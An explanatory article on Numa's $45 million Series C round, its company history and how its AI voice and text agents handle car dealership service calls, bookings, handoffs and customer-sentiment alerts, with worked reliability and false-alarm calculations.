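# Numa's $45 million funding round and AI agents in car dealerships

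## What did Numa announce, and what work does a dealership do?

Numa, a software company in Oakland, California, sells AI agents to car dealerships. An AI agent is software built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that takes actions in other systems, such as booking an appointment, as well as producing text or speech. Numa's agents answer a dealership's calls and texts, book repairs, update customers on the work on their cars and respond to people who want to buy. On 16 November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $45 million in a Series C round. Start-ups sell new shares to investors in a seed round, then in Series A, B, C and so on. By Series C, a company normally has paying customers and wants money to grow faster.

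### The round

Blue Cloud Ventures, a venture capital firm, led the round. Grigera Naón (2026) gives the fullest list of the other investors in *AI startup Numa raises $45 million to help car dealerships*, an article for Fortune: Threshold Ventures, Costanoa Ventures, Touring Capital, Google's AI fund Gradient Ventures, the Japanese conglomerate Mitsui and the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine. Five of the seven had invested in Numa before. Blue Cloud and Tokio Marine do not appear among the backers of its earlier rounds. Having an outside lead investor makes the price somewhat more credible, since existing shareholders have their own reasons to favor a high one. The round brings Numa's total funding to $96 million.

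Numa will use the money to hire more engineers, according to Tasso Roumeliotis, its co-founder and chief executive. The company has about 160 employees. It does most of its sales and marketing from an office in Kansas City and develops its AI at one in Montreal. Its headquarters are in the Bay Area.

The best-known number in the coverage, a $500 million valuation, came from a source "familiar with the company" whom Grigera Naón does not name. It is a post-money valuation, meaning that it includes the money just invested, so $45 million of new shares would amount to 9% of the company. Popa (2026) noted in *Numa raises $45M to put AI agents to work in car dealerships*, on the technology site The Next Web, that Numa itself gave no valuation. The figure may well be right, but it rests on one anonymous person, and what it implies depends on Numa's revenue, which the company has not disclosed.

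Popa's other figures come from the company's press release. More than 1,500 dealerships in the United States and Canada use the software, which has handled over a billion conversations and booked more than four million appointments. Numa's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, has tripled in a year. A dealership paying $1,000 a month would add $12,000 to ARR. Numa published no starting figure, so the tripling could mean growth from $3 million to $9 million or from $15 million to $45 million.

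Companies also have some latitude in what they count as recurring revenue. When Numa launched its first appointment-booking agent, dealers paid only for appointments the AI booked from start to finish (Numa, 2025). Such income varies with use, so a company has to decide whether to include it in ARR.

The billion is probably a count of calls, texts and chats, as Chaturvedi (2026) describes it in *Numa Raises $45 Million in Series C Led by Blue Cloud Ventures*. Spread over 1,500 dealerships, it comes to roughly 670,000 each, or about 600 a day for three years, and more than half of those dealerships have been customers for at most a little over two years. Whole conversations could hardly add up to that total, but single text messages could, particularly if Numa counts the ones that employees write.

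### From landlines to dealerships

Numa's four founders, Roumeliotis, Joel Grossman, Andy Ruff and Steven Ginn, had worked together at Location Labs, a company that used the GPS in mobile phones to help people keep track of one another. Roumeliotis had built that business and sold it to AVG, a maker of security software. AVG's *Acquisitions*, a note to its annual report for 2015, dates the purchase to 15 October 2014, not 2015, as Grigera Naón reports.

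Accounts of the price also differ. Numa's team page, *Building AI that rearchitects car dealership operations*, gives it as $220 million. That was the most the sellers could get under the terms in SecurityWeek's *AVG to Acquire Mobile Security Firm Location Labs*, with $140 million at first and up to $80 million over the next two years if the business met certain targets. AVG's books recorded a purchase price of $181.9 million and a separate obligation of $39.5 million to redeem shares that some Location Labs employees held, which add up to about $221 million. Numa's round number is therefore a fair description of the whole deal, though AVG paid less than that up front.

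After the sale, Roumeliotis joined the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson (DFJ) as an entrepreneur-in-residence, a position investment firms give to founders who are between companies. Former colleagues from Location Labs proposed starting something new, and they launched NumberAI in 2017. (Global Venturing's *NumberAI calls in Gradient for series A* (2019) gives 2016 as the founding year.) DFJ invested $1.6 million in seed money. In January 2019, Costanoa led a $10.5 million Series A round, which Gradient and DFJ joined.

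At that time, the product let small businesses receive and answer text messages on their existing landline numbers, and it turned phone calls into text conversations. It had little to do with cars. The software, already called Numa, learned answers from how employees dealt with customers. VentureBeat's *NumberAI raises $10.5 million to add texting intelligence to business landlines* gives the example of a prompt to the owner, shortly before Halloween, about whether opening hours would change. A restaurant could look up how much the person texting usually spent. Restaurants still seem to have been prominent in 2020, since much of the press coverage Numa lists for that spring and summer is about taking food orders by phone and text.

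Some of the company's customers were car dealerships, where the founders found problems beyond missed messages. Employees handled calls, paperwork and follow-ups by hand while customers waited. The company narrowed its business to dealerships and took the name of its product, Numa. It has given no exact date for the change, but its statistics on callers go back to 2022, so the shift probably came not long after the restaurant period. The company was still officially NumberAI Inc. when SiliconANGLE's *Numa raises $32M to develop AI tools for car dealerships* (2024) covered its next funding round.

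Numa raised a $32 million Series B in October 2024, led jointly by Touring Capital and Mitsui. Mitsui also had a commercial interest in the car trade, with annual profits of $1.2 billion from its automotive and mobility business, according to Digital Dealer's *Numa Raises $32 million to Power the AI-Native Auto Dealership* (2024). Numa was not yet profitable, though SiliconANGLE cited a report that it was close to breaking even on cash flow.

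Numa began buying other companies in 2026. In April, Numa (2026) announced the purchase of Ficus, which made AI software for car sales teams. In August, it bought SocketTime, which makes software for service departments, according to Overby's (2026) trade press article *Numa acquires fixed-ops software company*. Pulse 2.0's *Numa Acquires SocketTime To Bring AI Into Dealership Service Operations* repeated the customer count that Numa had given in the spring. The customer counts, including that one, are as follows.

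| Date | Dealerships using Numa | Total raised so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | more than 600 | $48 million | Digital Dealer |
| January 2025 | more than 700 | $48 million | Numa |
| April 2026 | more than 1,300 | $55 million | Numa |
| August 2026 | more than 1,300 | $50 million | Pulse 2.0 |
| November 2026 | more than 1,500 | $96 million | Grigera Naón |

Every customer count in the table comes from Numa, and each is a rounded minimum. Even so, the counts show clear growth, with the number of dealerships increasing about two and a half times in 25 months. A dealership here seems to mean one location, which the trade calls a "rooftop", so a group with twenty stores would count twenty times. The counts don't show how much of the software each store uses or what it pays. The jump from August to November may reflect rapid sales, an August figure that was already out of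 date, or customers who came with SocketTime.

The funding totals are inconsistent. Numa's total was given as $55 million in April but $50 million in August, though a running total cannot fall. Subtracting the new $45 million from the stated total of $96 million leaves $51 million. The four rounds with published sizes add up to $89.1 million, about $7 million less than the stated total. Smaller investments that Numa never announced would be the obvious explanation for that gap. These discrepancies are minor, but $96 million is best read as the company's own tally.

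### One car through the service department

A typical dealership has plenty of software. Its difficulty is more that the information a customer wants is spread across several separate systems, and an employee has to put it together while the phone rings. Mir Arif, Blue Cloud's managing partner, told Fortune that dealerships are all still working with old software "or literally pen and paper", which is surely too strong as a description of the whole trade.

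Numa builds its product for franchised dealerships, which are businesses with a carmaker's permission to sell that maker's new cars. These dealerships sell new and used cars, and they also run what the trade calls fixed operations, meaning service, parts and body repair. Numa's work with dealerships began in fixed operations, and what its agents do there is easiest to understand by following one car through a visit. Dealerships differ in the details, and in a small one the same person may do several of the jobs below.

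Suppose a four-year-old car starts to squeal when it brakes, and its owner calls the dealership at eight on a Monday morning. The call may go to a service advisor, the employee who greets service customers, writes up the work and keeps them informed. At that hour the advisor is probably at the counter with a line of people dropping off their cars, and must either keep them waiting or let the phone ring. Many larger dealerships therefore have a business development center (BDC), a team that answers and makes calls to book sales and service appointments. The BDC has time for the caller but is further from the workshop and knows less about what is happening there. If neither picks up, the owner leaves a voicemail or calls another garage.

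Whoever answers has to find out which car it is, what is wrong with it and when it can come in. The car's details are in the dealership management system (DMS), the central software in which a dealership keeps its customer, vehicle, repair, parts and accounting records. CDK Global, Reynolds and Reynolds, and Tekion all sell one. The DMS shows that the owner bought the car from the dealership and last brought it in eleven months ago, so an oil change is nearly due as well. A second program, the scheduler, holds the service department's appointment calendar and capacity. Finding an open slot is not enough, because brake noise takes time to diagnose, a technician with the right training has to be on shift, and the owner may want a loan car for the day. If an employee books the visit as a plain oil change, the workshop will discover the mistake on the day of the appointment.

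On Wednesday the owner brings the car in. The advisor notes the mileage, walks round the car to look for existing damage, and asks at what speed the noise happens and whether it happens when the brakes are cold. Then the advisor opens a repair order, the record for this visit that lists the work, its status and its price. Each job has its own line, and different parties may pay for different lines. The owner pays for the oil change. If a defective part is causing the squeal and the warranty still covers it, the carmaker pays for that repair. The owner signs, the advisor promises the car for four o'clock, and the repair order goes to the workshop, where someone assigns it to a technician.

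The technician does the work on the order and usually inspects the rest of the car, because an inspection protects the customer and brings in further work. Some dealerships automate part of the inspection. In January Numa (2026) announced a link with UVeye, whose AI systems inspect vehicles. The link shows the inspection results to the service advisor. On this car the technician finds front brake pads that are nearly worn through and two tires worn close to the legal limit.

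Neither job can start without the owner's approval. The advisor gets a price from the parts counter, checks that the pads are in stock, adds the labor, and calls the owner, who is in a meeting. For the next hour and a half, the car occupies a lift that the technician could use for another job, and it may not be ready by four o'clock as promised. When the owner calls back, the advisor is on another line. A text message would have helped here, which is one reason Numa, which began with texting on landlines, found customers among dealerships.

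The owner agrees to the brake pads, turns down the tires, and wonders aloud whether the car is worth spending more on. That remark could be worth more to the dealership than the repair, because an owner with doubts about an old car might buy a new one. But following up is the sales department's job, and sales uses another program, the customer relationship management system (CRM), to record leads and follow-up. Nobody in sales will hear of the remark unless the advisor tells a salesperson or types it into the CRM.

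At half past two the owner calls again to ask whether the car is ready. *The AI Operating System for Car Dealerships*, Numa's main sales page, uses the example of a caller who learns that the car is waiting on a part and will be ready on Thursday. To give that answer, an employee has to find the repair order, see whether the technician has updated it, and perhaps go and ask at the parts counter. Matt Sokolowski, chief operating officer of the dealer group Willis Auto Campus, said in Numa's April release that before it used the software its team was "constantly fielding a high volume of inbound calls" from customers who wanted updates or were frustrated. Sokolowski was speaking as a satisfied customer in a vendor's announcement, but the complaint is easy to believe. It also helps to explain why Numa bought SocketTime. Pulse 2.0 reported that the purchase was meant to give Numa's AI access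 to repair orders, dispatch decisions, inspections, approvals and promised times in addition to customer conversations, which may not show why a car is late.

The owner picks up the car at five, an hour after the promised time. The advisor explains the bill and takes payment. If the carmaker owes money for a warranty repair, the dealership still has to file a claim that documents the fault and the work. Roumeliotis called this "a drudgery of a job that nobody wants to do". Numa also sells software for this paperwork.

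A few days later the carmaker sends the owner a survey. It uses the answers to calculate a customer satisfaction index (CSI), a score that compares the dealership with others selling the same brand. Willis Auto Campus sells nine brands, so it has nine scores. Sokolowski said only two of them were above the national average for service before the dealership used Numa. Carmakers may tie bonus payments to the score, which gives managers a reason to care about an unreturned phone call even when the repair was faultless. But by the time the survey comes back, the owner has been home for days and the advisor who missed the call on Wednesday has served many other customers.

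## How does an AI agent handle a call to the service department?

Numa's agents can answer calls when service advisors are too busy to pick up. The company's sales guides describe what happens next in some detail and name the dealership systems involved. They cover the speech software and the models in much less detail, so engineers' accounts of voice agents in general are better sources on the inner workings. In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built at Salesforce and report the timing of each part.

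For example, a pickup truck owner might call on a Tuesday morning, ask for an oil change on Thursday and mention that an orange warning light has come on.

### From the phone line to the appointment book

The owner dials the dealership's usual number, so the phone system has to pass the call to Numa's software. Hodges writes in *A 2026 Guide on Voice AI for Car Dealerships*, which Numa publishes, that most products of this kind connect by number forwarding or SIP trunking. Forwarding is a setting at the phone company. In *How do I forward my missed calls to Numa?*, a help page more than five years old, Ruff tells businesses to forward calls when the line is busy or nobody answers. Some lines can't forward calls this way. Numa's *Setup Instructions* for customers of the carrier Sonic suggest making the Numa number the main one and having Numa ring the old phone instead.

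A SIP trunk carries a business's calls over the internet using the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), a standard for setting up such calls. It gives the software more control over what happens when something breaks. IBM's *Phone integration configuration*, which covers a comparable phone assistant, describes an error code that the software can send during an outage so that the phone company reroutes the call to another region.

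A dealership can also choose who answers first. Numa's *The Calls That Leave* describes a setup in which employees get the first chance to answer, and the AI picks up in under two seconds when they can't. Numa's *Operator*, a page about its AI receptionist, describes software that answers every call before any employee does.

When a call comes in, Numa looks up the caller's number in the dealership's DMS. Shang writes in *Numa Dealership Integrations* that this brings up the customer's name, vehicle history and active service visits before anyone answers. Hamilton, in *How Automated Service Scheduling Systems actually Function at a Dealership*, another Numa guide, adds the mileage and any repairs the customer turned down last time. But a phone number doesn't always identify the customer or the vehicle. A couple may share one and own two trucks, so a careful agent will still ask which vehicle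 needs the oil change.

Next, in the usual design, a speech recognizer converts the owner's speech to text for the language model. It receives the sound in slices of about 20 milliseconds and returns provisional text while the owner is still talking. It then returns a final version, and only that version goes to the language model.

Speech recognition gets most words right but is less accurate on some of the words that matter most. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, built three agents to negotiate freight rates. They played all three the same 47 telephone-quality recordings of one speaker, over 77 calls per agent. The two agents with a separate recognizer got about one word in twenty wrong, but about one sum of money in eight. Service calls contain few sums but many dates, times,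 mileages and license plates, which probably cause similar trouble. The test used a single speaker and no real phone network, so it doesn't show how well the agents handle strong accents or bad connections.

The software also has to work out when the owner has finished speaking. People usually reply to each other within 200 milliseconds. The agent that Qiu and colleagues built waits for 700 milliseconds of silence, and the truck owner could easily pause for longer than that between saying "Thursday" and mentioning the warning light. If the wait is too short, the agent interrupts, but if it is too long, the owner wonders whether the line has dropped. Some systems add a small model that judges whether a sentence sounds complete. In one of the freight agents, that model missed the end of the caller's line in 31% of responses, and the agent then waited 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6.

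The language model then receives the text, the conversation so far, the dealership's instructions and a list of tools. A tool is an operation that other software can carry out, such as searching a calendar. The model produces either words for the caller or a tool call, a structured request to run one of the tools. Qiu and colleagues set up their agent as a hospital receptionist with five tools, including ones for checking availability and scheduling appointments. When the model produces a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces words to speak.

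For the truck, the tool call might contain the customer, the vehicle, Thursday's date and two jobs, an oil change and a diagnosis of the light. Schirmer's *Why Fixed Ops Teams Are Using AI Appointments for Service* gives a similar example for Numa, in which a good system combines a check-engine light and a tire rotation into one appointment. The tool call has to include all the details. In the part of a call that Consumer Reports printed, a car owner suggests 11 and Pam, a rival company's voice agent, reserves "the 11 a.m. spot", but nobody settles the day.

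Ordinary program code checks and runs the model's tool calls, so the model never accesses the calendar directly, and a developer can set limits that hold whatever the model produces. In the freight test, only the pricing tool contained the maximum price, and it rejected any higher offer. A dealership's booking tool could likewise reject a 4 p.m. appointment for an all-day repair.

The scheduler returns the open times. According to Hamilton, Numa's search considers how long the job will take and whether a technician with the right certification is free. With Xtime, one of the schedulers Numa connects to, the agent can also arrange a loan car, a shuttle or an Uber, Shang writes. The results depend on the calendar's settings. Toma, a competitor, warns dealers that its agent sees the openings in Xtime's web scheduler, not the department's internal configuration. Someone has to set the web limits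 to "No Limit" for the agent to offer times based on the workshop's real capacity. Numa's connection may work differently, but Numa concedes in *Best Appointment Scheduling Software for Car Dealerships* that the DMS makers' own scheduling tools offer more depth in some cases, especially with complicated service menus.

The agent offers 8:30, the owner accepts, and the software adds the appointment to the scheduler. A text message confirms the appointment, and Hamilton says reminders follow one or two days before the visit and again that morning. Afterwards, Numa copies the recording, the transcript and a summary to the dealership's CRM.

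The data passed at each step are roughly as follows. The company's guides describe the steps marked "Numa", and those marked "usual design" are inferred from how engineers generally build voice agents.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the call | caller's number, live sound | an open line to the agent | Numa |
| Finding the customer | caller's number | name, truck, past and current visits | Numa |
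| Recognizing speech | sound in short slices | text | usual design |
| Detecting the end of a turn | sound, sometimes text | a signal to reply | usual design |
| Running the language model | text, conversation, instructions, list of tools | words or a tool call | usual design |
| Searching the calendar | truck, two jobs, Thursday | open times | Numa |
| Booking | customer, truck, jobs, 8:30 | an entry in the scheduler | Numa |
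| Speaking | text of the reply | sound | usual design |
| Confirming | appointment details, mobile number | a text message | Numa |
| Keeping a record | the whole call | recording, transcript and summary | Numa |

### Reading from the dealership's systems and writing to them

An AI agent may have permission to read a dealership's records but not to change them. It could then see that 8:30 is free, but an employee would still have to enter the appointment. Schirmer calls such a product a lead capture tool. An agent that can enter appointments but can't see current openings is arguably worse, because it would book from a fixed list of times and could schedule two trucks for the same lift at the same time.

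Live booking therefore needs both, close together in time. While the truck owner considers the 8:30 slot, someone else may book it on the dealership's website. In a sound system, the scheduler checks the slot again when it writes the booking, and the agent waits for the scheduler to accept the appointment before telling the owner it is booked. Hamilton writes that deep integration books against what is available when the customer says yes, which would require such a check.

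Numa's guides are unclear about where the appointment goes. Hamilton says that it goes straight into the DMS, but then lists Xtime, a scheduler, among the DMS brands. Shang calls the link with Reynolds and Reynolds fully bidirectional, but describes Numa sending back only a record of the conversation. Shang also says that appointments go into Xtime, DealerFX, Tekion's scheduler or one that Numa supplies. The clearest statement is Numa's (2026) March announcement that its Appointment Agent books directly into Tekion's service scheduler.

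Numa often says it works with about 90% of the DMS market. The product answers on SourceForge, a software directory, give the same figure and name six systems. The figure doesn't distinguish a connection that finds the truck owner's name from one that books the visit, though the first is much less useful. Hodges sensibly advises dealers to ask any vendor exactly which functions it supports, because reading repair status, writing appointments and synchronizing customer records each take separate integration work. DMS companies also decide who gets access to their systems, which gives them power over Numa.

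Even with a perfect connection, the agent can retrieve only what employees have entered. If the technician finished the truck at noon but hasn't updated the repair order, the agent will tell a caller at one o'clock that the work is still going on.

### A chain of models or a single one

A cascade runs a speech recognizer, a language model and a speech synthesizer in sequence. A speech-to-speech model instead takes in sound and produces sound without separate stages for recognition and synthesis. Some of these models can listen while they speak. Popoca Moran and colleagues compared GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, with two cascades run with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit.

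| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for an answer | 2.6 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Median wait without a tool call | 1.8 s | 2.1 s | 2.1 s |
| Median wait with a tool call | 2.8 s | 3.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Errors on all words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Errors on sums of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls in which an "ok" spoken over the agent led to a registered agreement | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

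Neither design is clearly faster. In a simple cascade, each part waits for the one before it to finish. *ChipChat* (2025) describes this weakness and a faster variant. Qiu and colleagues shorten the wait by sending the first sentence to the synthesizer while the language model is still producing the rest. They estimate that this reduces the delay from 1.6 seconds to 0.9. In the freight test, LiveKit took an extra half-second because the sound had to travel to a server and back. Without that, the two cascades were equally fast. A tool call added about a second in all three agents, more than any difference between them. Those tools ran on the researchers' own software, whereas a dealership's scheduler is an outside service and would add to the wait if it were slow.

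Published delays are often much shorter than these. Qiu and colleagues report 0.755 seconds, which covers the language model's first output, the wait for a complete sentence, and synthesis. It excludes speech recognition and the 0.7 seconds of silence after which the agent begins. OpenAI gives 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but the listener in the freight test waited three times as long, mostly because the sound had to travel through OpenAI's service and back. *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that a delay is meaningful only when its start and end are clear. Numa's "under two seconds" is the time it takes to pick up the phone, so a dealer can't use it to estimate how long the truck owner will wait after each sentence.

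Interruptions matter more for booking. People say "uh-huh" and "ok" to show that they are listening, and with default settings both cascades stopped talking at almost every such sound. Sometimes they also took the sound as an answer, so five freight calls ended in agreements that the caller had not made. Fifteen calls per agent are too few to show that GPT-Live is safer, and a developer could change the cascades' settings. But the same mistake could easily happen at a dealership, where a truck owner who murmurs "ok" while the agent is listing times might be booked for the first one. *Voice Agents* recommends getting explicit authorization before consequential actions. For an appointment, that could mean reading back the day, time and jobs and waiting for a clear yes.

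Speech-to-speech models have not always handled interruptions well either. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on simulated customer-service calls with noise and varied accents. OpenAI's model at the time replied fastest, in 0.9 seconds, but scored only 6% on selectivity, a measure of whether an agent carries on through coughs, murmurs and remarks to someone else in the room. xAI's model had the highest interruption rate, at 84%. The three models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

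A cascade is easier to control. Developers can measure each part separately, replace a weak recognizer, and check the text of a reply before the caller hears it. They can't observe or adjust the internal stages of a speech-to-speech model. But a cascade loses tone of voice when it turns speech into text. A customer who says "that's just great" through clenched teeth looks satisfied in the transcript, which is a problem for a product that is supposed to notice unhappy customers. The designs also overlap, since GPT-Live sent its tool calls in the freight test to the same text model that ran the cascades.

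Cost is harder to compare. A cascade may mean paying three suppliers, but the buyer can replace any of them with a cheaper one. A single model has fewer parts to maintain but makes the buyer more dependent on whoever runs it. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni, an open speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba, replied in 0.7 seconds through a paid cloud service but took 146 seconds when they ran the whole model on their own hardware. The fast version of its speech component was available only in the cloud. Sound quality may also suffer, since *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) notes that models that listen and speak at once often produce poorer speech.

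Numa probably uses a cascade, which Qiu and colleagues described in March 2026 as the design behind all voice agents in commercial use. Numa's agents also handle text messages, and a language model that works in text can serve both channels. Hodges writes that Numa built its system around voice from the start, but this is hard to reconcile with its first product, which turned phone calls into texts.

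Numa has disclosed little about its models, and not recently. AIM Research's *Numa’s $32M AI Bet is Set to Transform Car Dealerships* reported in 2024 that Numa uses in-house models trained on data from carmakers, DMSs and real conversations between dealerships and customers. Numa had about 70 employees then, so it is unlikely to have trained a large language model from scratch. It more likely adapted existing models or trained small ones for narrow jobs, such as recognizing that a caller wants the parts counter. Either would fairly count as "in-house". Roumeliotis did not address at the time the legal question of whether customers had agreed to this use of their conversations.

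### More freedom than a phone menu, and more ways to fail

Older phone systems relied on menus or scripts. With a menu ("press 1 for service"), callers choose the department themselves, and those who don't know whether a question belongs to service or parts have to guess. The talking bots of a few years ago accepted speech but followed a decision tree that matched expected words to prepared replies. Numa's *AI Voice Agents for Car Dealerships* gives the example of a customer who wants the same service as last month and adds that the check-engine light has come on. A language model doesn't need a separate branch for that combination, as a scripted bot would. It can also cope when the caller changes Wednesday to Thursday halfway through, an example from Numa's *What Is an AI Voice Agent?*

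The old phone menus are predictable, though Numa has an obvious interest in making them look hopeless. The software almost never mistakes one key for another, and a developer can test every path through a menu before a customer hears it, whereas nobody can test every possible conversation with a language model.

A booking also depends on several things going right in the same call. For the truck owner, the software has to recognize the words, find the right customer and vehicle, identify both jobs, offer a time that is really free, and write the appointment correctly. If each of these five steps succeeds 98% of the time, and a failure in one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all five succeed is

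0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904.

About one call in ten goes wrong at some step, even though each step looks very reliable on its own. For 98% of calls to succeed, each step would have to succeed 99.6% of the time.

These figures are illustrative and don't measure Numa's agents. Real failures are probably connected, since a bad line can cause errors in the words, the name and the date in the same call. With failures concentrated in fewer calls, more calls would succeed, from 90% if no two failures fell in the same call to 98% if they always fell together. The simple multiplication is therefore close to the worst case. An agent can also correct some errors by reading the details back to the owner. If that caught half of the errors at every step, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole call about 95%.

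The more often a customer calls, the more likely the agent is to fail at least once. Researchers measure this with Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and *DuplexWorld* (2026) applies it to voice agents. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on each call, a customer who books five visits by phone has only about a 60% chance that every call succeeds.

### When a person takes over

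The software can partly address these failures by passing the call to an employee, which the trade calls a handoff. According to Numa's *The Calls That Leave*, this happens when the caller asks for a person, makes a complaint or raises a complicated repair question, or when the software classes the call as needing human judgment. SourceForge's listing also includes callers who sound frustrated.

Numa promises a warm transfer, in which the advisor sees the caller's name, vehicle, request and relevant DMS records before the call connects. In a cold transfer, the employee knows nothing about the call when the phone rings. The advisor can find more context in Numa's Smart Inbox, the screen where employees follow customer conversations. It includes earlier calls and texts, repair orders, appointments and colleagues' notes, according to Used Car News' *Numa Introduces Voice AI for Dealer Inbox*.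 For the truck, the advisor might read that the owner wants an oil change on Thursday, has an orange light on the dashboard and has not yet accepted a time.

Dealerships use the software because advisors are busy, so the advisor may not answer the transferred call. Operator then returns to the caller, and the recording and transcript go to the inbox if the dealership has one. Handoffs seem to be a weak point across the industry. Hamilton cites a 2025 study by the research firm Pied Piper in which service calls scored substantially worse when an AI passed them to an employee partway through.

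According to Hodges's guide, the AI should handle appointment bookings and changes, questions about repair status that the DMS can answer, and basic questions about opening hours, location and services. It should also take after-hours calls and overflow calls at busy times. People should handle diagnostic conversations, angry customers, discussions about authorizing repairs with different costs, trade-ins and vehicle purchases, and disputes over warranties or failed repairs. Hodges warns that a dealership that treats the AI as a substitute for its staff will have trouble with its customer satisfaction scores within 90 days.

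Numa's products don't follow this division. The guide has the AI tell customers whether their car is ready, while Operator sends the same question to the advisor. It reserves vehicle purchases for people, but Popa reports that Numa introduced a sales agent this year that can suggest another car if the one a buyer wanted has sold. These may be different products or settings, and a dealer would have to ask which applies.

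The hardest decision is how much of the diagnosis to give the agent. Hodges uses a noise on left turns on cold mornings as an example of a call that a person should handle, but Schirmer praises software that asks whether a noise comes when the driver turns or brakes. These views are compatible if the agent only collects symptoms for the technician and leaves the explanation to the workshop. Even that rule may be hard to apply to the truck's warning light, because a steady orange light can often wait until Thursday, but a flashing check-engine light may mean that the owner should stop driving. An agent that never asks whether the light is steady or flashing can still book the right truck for the right jobs at 8:30, and the dealership will count the call as a success in its reports.

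## What else do Numa's agents do?

A customer who books a repair in one call often contacts the dealership again that day. *Built for how Ford dealers operate*, a Numa sales page, follows the owner of a 2019 F-150 pickup through one day. The owner calls at 7:06 a.m., texts at lunchtime to ask about the truck, gets annoyed about the wait at 2:50 p.m. and is talking about a trade-in by 5:20 p.m. A different part of Numa's software handles each exchange.

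The table lists the main functions. Numa seldom names the employee responsible for the result, so the last column is based partly on how dealerships usually divide the work. The warranty row is mostly inference.

| Function | Input | Decision | Output | Employee responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair status | customer's text, repair order | which order, what to report | a reply by text | service advisor |
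| LiveCSI | calls, voicemails, texts, chats | whether the customer is unhappy | a score, an alert, a suggested remedy | service manager or general manager |
| Opportunities | declined repairs, recalls, possible trade-ins | whom to contact first | a message, sometimes an appointment | service advisor or salesperson |
| Call scoring | recordings of employees' calls | how well the employee did | a score, a summary, coaching | the employee's manager |
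| Warranty paperwork | repair order, technician's notes | what the claim needs | a completed form | whoever files the claim |
| Numa for Sales | buyer's needs, budget and trade-in, inventory | which vehicles fit | a test drive, a sales lead | salesperson |

### Repair status by text

When a customer texts to ask how a repair is going, Numa's software finds the open repair order in the dealer management system (DMS) and replies in the same thread. According to Muller in *Numa CEO Tasso Roumeliotis on the Millionaire Car Salesman Podcast*, an article on Numa's site, Roumeliotis says such questions make up more than 40% of calls to a service department. Numa describes the status as real-time in its answers on SourceForge, though it is only as current as the technician's last entry.

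Roumeliotis also wants the software to act before the customer asks. His article *Your Customer Has a New Edge* (2026), in the trade outlet Digital Dealer, gives the example of a Mrs. Johnson, who has waited four hours for news. The technician's notes are unclear and the advisor hasn't replied. The software drafts an update, notifies the advisor and, if necessary, alerts the service manager. But the draft can't explain the delay if the notes don't. Roumeliotis said on the podcast that a message can just tell the customer that work is under way and more news will follow. Even then, the advisor should check that somebody is working on the car.

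### LiveCSI and heat cases

Numa launched LiveCSI in January. It checks calls, texts and chats for slow replies, a frustrated tone and unresolved problems, according to Car Dealership Guy News (2026). It is meant to find what Numa calls heat cases. Ginn defines a heat case in *Real-Time Customer Sentiment Monitoring for Car Dealerships* as a frustrated customer who has not yet complained or answered a survey and whom the dealership could still win back. Roumeliotis uses the term more broadly and includes people who swear on voicemail.

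The software evaluates the conversations every 15 minutes and sorts them into red, neutral and green groups on a dashboard. It also assesses how the employee handled the conversation, including whether the advisor showed empathy and solved the problem. This is fast enough for staff to contact an unhappy customer while the vehicle is still being serviced, but too slow for them to step in during a bad call.

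Numa's accounts differ on who gets the alert. Ginn says it goes to the service manager, while Used Car News mentions advisors or managers. On the Ford page, it goes to the general manager at 2:50, and at 4:05 a reminder "climbs the chain" to the service director, who would normally rank below the general manager. The order is probably configurable.

The manager also gets a suggested plan for winning the customer back. Roumeliotis told the podcast that Numa was working towards a "do it for me" button that would have an agent carry out the plan by contacting the customer or giving a discount. Numa said in its April release that 54% of heat cases were "automatically resolved", but didn't explain how.

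LiveCSI has an advantage over carmakers' surveys because it covers everyone who calls or writes, on the same day. Roumeliotis says that only 2% to 10% of customers answer the surveys and that dealers wait 45 days for the results. LiveCSI still misses unhappy customers who say nothing, and it may miss sarcasm if it works from transcripts.

Numa's LiveCSI score is also not the CSI on which carmakers base bonuses. Roumeliotis says that CSI drops 40 points when advisors ignore 60% of customers' messages. If he means LiveCSI, which already counts slow replies as a bad sign, part of the drop comes from how the score is calculated.

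### How many alerts would be right?

Unhappy customers are a minority, so even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations involve an unhappy customer, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of each group. It would flag 45 unhappy customers and 95 others. These figures rest on assumptions, and Numa has published no error rates.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
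|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not unhappy | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are correct is

45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 45 ÷ 140 ≈ 32%.

About two in three alerts are wrong, because 10% of the many satisfied customers is more people than 90% of the few unhappy ones. The detector would still be useful, because a manager would find about seven unhappy customers in 140 random conversations but 45 in the 140 that it flagged. A false alarm may only lead to a friendly call to a satisfied customer.

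The easiest way to improve the alerts is to make fewer mistakes about contented customers, who are the majority. If the detector were right about 99% of them, it would raise about 55 alerts, and 45 would be correct.

Numa reports 33 heat cases per 1,000 customers. If that is the number LiveCSI flags, its false-alarm rate must be well below the assumed 10%, since even 33 wrong flags among 950 people would be only 3.5%. But if 50 customers are unhappy, it would miss at least 17 of them. If 33 is instead the true number of unhappy customers, fewer than a quarter of the 90% detector's alerts would be correct, a lower share than in the example.

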